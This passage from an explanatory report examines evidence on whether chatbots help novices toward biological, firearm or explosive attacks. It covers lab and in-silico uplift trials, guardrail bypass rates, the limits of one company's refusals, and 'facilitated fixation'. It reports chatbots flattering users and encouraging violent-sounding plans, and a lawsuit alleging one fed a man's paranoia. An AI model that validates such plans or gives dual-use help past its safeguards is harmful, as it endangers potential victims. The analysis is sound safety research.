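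To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The result suggests that chatbots make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with chatbots making no difference or even lowering the chance of success. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 percent. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Still, a very large effect looks unlikely for the chatbots of mid-2025.

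The DNA assembly task bears directly on GAO's claim about speed. People with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says that the chatbots would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with chatbots came to think less of them, while people without them grew more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

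The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly what a novice gains when that layer of the guardrail is removed. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Attackers would have to arrange all of that themselves and would probably do worse than the participants. But they could also study at home, which the participants could not, and take longer than eight weeks.

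The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. That could have biased the study, but the researchers registered their design in advance, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group each came from.

### What newer models might change

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge the idea that the low success rates support the view that hands-on skill, not information, holds novices back. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND, they reviewed the participants' chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

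In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and then join them. The notebooks show that only 29 people in the chatbot group had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41 percent. Of the others in the group, 27 had chosen the wrong pieces by their last attempt and four had used the wrong method. The original count gave a success rate of 21 percent, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. That count was based on the 56 people who had requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them.

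Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper limit, because some of the people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, bad advice seems to explain a good part of the failure, and a developer can fix bad advice much more easily than poor lab technique. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial would probably find more uplift. But no outside group appears to have published a later laboratory trial, and a model's ability to give the right answer helps only if the novice asks for that answer, believes it and can act on it.

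Even the 2025 models helped novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared.

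The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. On a written test, a novice can copy the chatbot's answer, so the score largely measures how accurate the model's answers are, whereas hands-on work also requires manual skill that a novice can't copy. Even on written tests, novices did not get all they could from the models. On one test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times reports, novices with chatbots scored 28 percent and experts 22 percent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. If people get better at using chatbots, uplift could grow even if the models don't improve.

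Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That is a poor result for the guardrails, though participants used a tool built for the study rather than the consumer apps. The samples were also small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tests and another 47 doing the coding tasks. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which an ordinary novice would not have.

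### Firearms, explosives and the next-best source

These biology results don't apply directly to other weapons. Planning a shooting takes much less laboratory skill than producing a virus, so a chatbot's help with planning could supply more of what an attacker lacks. But far more has been published about guns than about virology, so a comparison group using a search engine would do better, which would reduce the chatbot's measured advantage. A biology trial can't show which effect is larger. Homemade explosives probably fall somewhere between guns and viruses.

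Uplift also depends on the attacker. RAND (2026), writing about biological weapons, argues that cutting off key materials and information may disrupt a lone individual with few resources or little expertise, but that a well-funded group or a state program can work around such barriers. If so, an average over all users is of little use. Refusals would matter most for people who could use the chatbot's answer but are least able to replace it.

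Both trials kept the comparison group from using any AI, including the AI summaries on search pages. This is the right way to measure what AI adds to older sources, but not the effect of a single company's refusal, because someone Claude refuses can try Gemini or a downloaded model. That person loses only the difference between Claude's answer and the best one available elsewhere.

For many questions about firearms, there may be almost no gap between what a chatbot withholds by refusing and what the user can get from another chatbot. The gap is probably wider for advanced biology, where open-weight models trail the best ones by some months. Defenders of the public-information argument could strengthen their case by pointing out that information need not be on the web if another chatbot will supply it. But the availability of other chatbots is an equally good argument for holding every company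 to the same standard, which would leave refused users with fewer alternatives.

### Encouragement

A chatbot might also make an attack more likely by changing how the user feels about it. Ringrose describes "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation and find it in the same system that helps them plan. Another threat-assessment specialist, who has psychiatric expertise, had seen such effects in about half a dozen recent cases. He told Mother Jones that technical information gives insecure people "a feeling of power" and that chatbots mirror a user's own thoughts back to him. If he is right, the same fact could affect a person differently when it comes from a chatbot he confides in instead of a library book, so the fact being public would not justify the chatbot's answer.

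In the specialists' accounts, a chatbot gives encouragement and information together, and the information is part of what encourages. The specialists do not claim that only encouragement matters, which would imply that a chatbot that withheld every technical detail but kept sympathizing would be nearly as dangerous as one that withheld nothing.

Some of the evidence comes from individual cases. Court documents describe a Pittsburgh man who treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" and used it to rationalize his views. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed the paranoia of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. Neither case shows what the man would have done without a chatbot, and one leading practitioner cautioned Mother Jones that individual examples don't prove the technology alone can cause violence.

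Casework also cannot show whether chatbots make violence more common overall, however many bad cases it includes, because specialists meet the people who have alarmed somebody. They would probably never hear about a man whom a chatbot talked out of a plan.

Direct tests show only that chatbots can be encouraging. In early April 2026, before his longer voice conversations, Follman typed a question to ChatGPT about keeping a rifle working and added that he planned to practice "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT gave him tips and the "good news" that the rifle could handle it. This encouragement was fairly mild and was more about the rifle than about him. ChatGPT's praise for his ideas in the later conversation is stronger evidence, but Follman never intended to act on them.

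### Studies that could settle these claims

A larger repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial, with 2026 models, would test the claim about laboratory skills. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Scoring how far each person got, instead of only who finished, would reduce the number of people needed. A third group should use the same models with their normal consumer safeguards switched on. Comparing the two chatbot groups would then show how much of the uplift the guardrails remove.

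Researchers cannot ask hundreds of volunteers to plan a bombing, so a test of GAO's claim about speed needs a harmless substitute task. Participants might plan to restore an old radio transmitter and run it lawfully at a public event, which would require them to find technical instructions, parts and a suitable place, choose a date and read the rules. One group would use a search engine, another an open-weight model and a third a leading chatbot. Experts who did not know which group had produced each plan would judge whether it would work, and the researchers would record how long each plan took to produce.

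If the search group needed weeks and the others hours, GAO's contrast would look sound. If the search group finished almost as quickly, with plans just as good, the public-information argument would be much stronger. Any gap between the two AI groups would indicate how much help one company's refusal withholds. The stand-in could not show how much the web contains about explosives. A few government investigators could check that by repeating GAO's scenarios with a search engine, under the same secrecy.

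A company could test for encouragement by randomly varying how ChatGPT or another chatbot refuses users whose conversations show violent anger. Half would get the current refusal, and half would get one that also challenges the plan and urges them to talk to someone. Neither half would get the information, so any difference in how many returned to the subject within a month would come from how the chatbot refused. Attacks would be too rare to use as the measure, and some users would move to another chatbot.

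That experiment would not show whether encouragement matters more than information. Researchers could test this with volunteers who have ordinary grievances, such as a dispute with a neighbor. The chatbot would either sympathize with volunteers or challenge them, and would either give or withhold practical details about making a formal complaint, which makes four groups. A week later, the researchers would ask the volunteers how angry they still were and whether they wanted to retaliate. Randomized trials have already measured how chatbots affect political opinions, so this method can detect changes of mind. If sympathy kept people angry and the practical details made no difference, the experiment would support the stricter claim about encouragement, at least for everyday anger.
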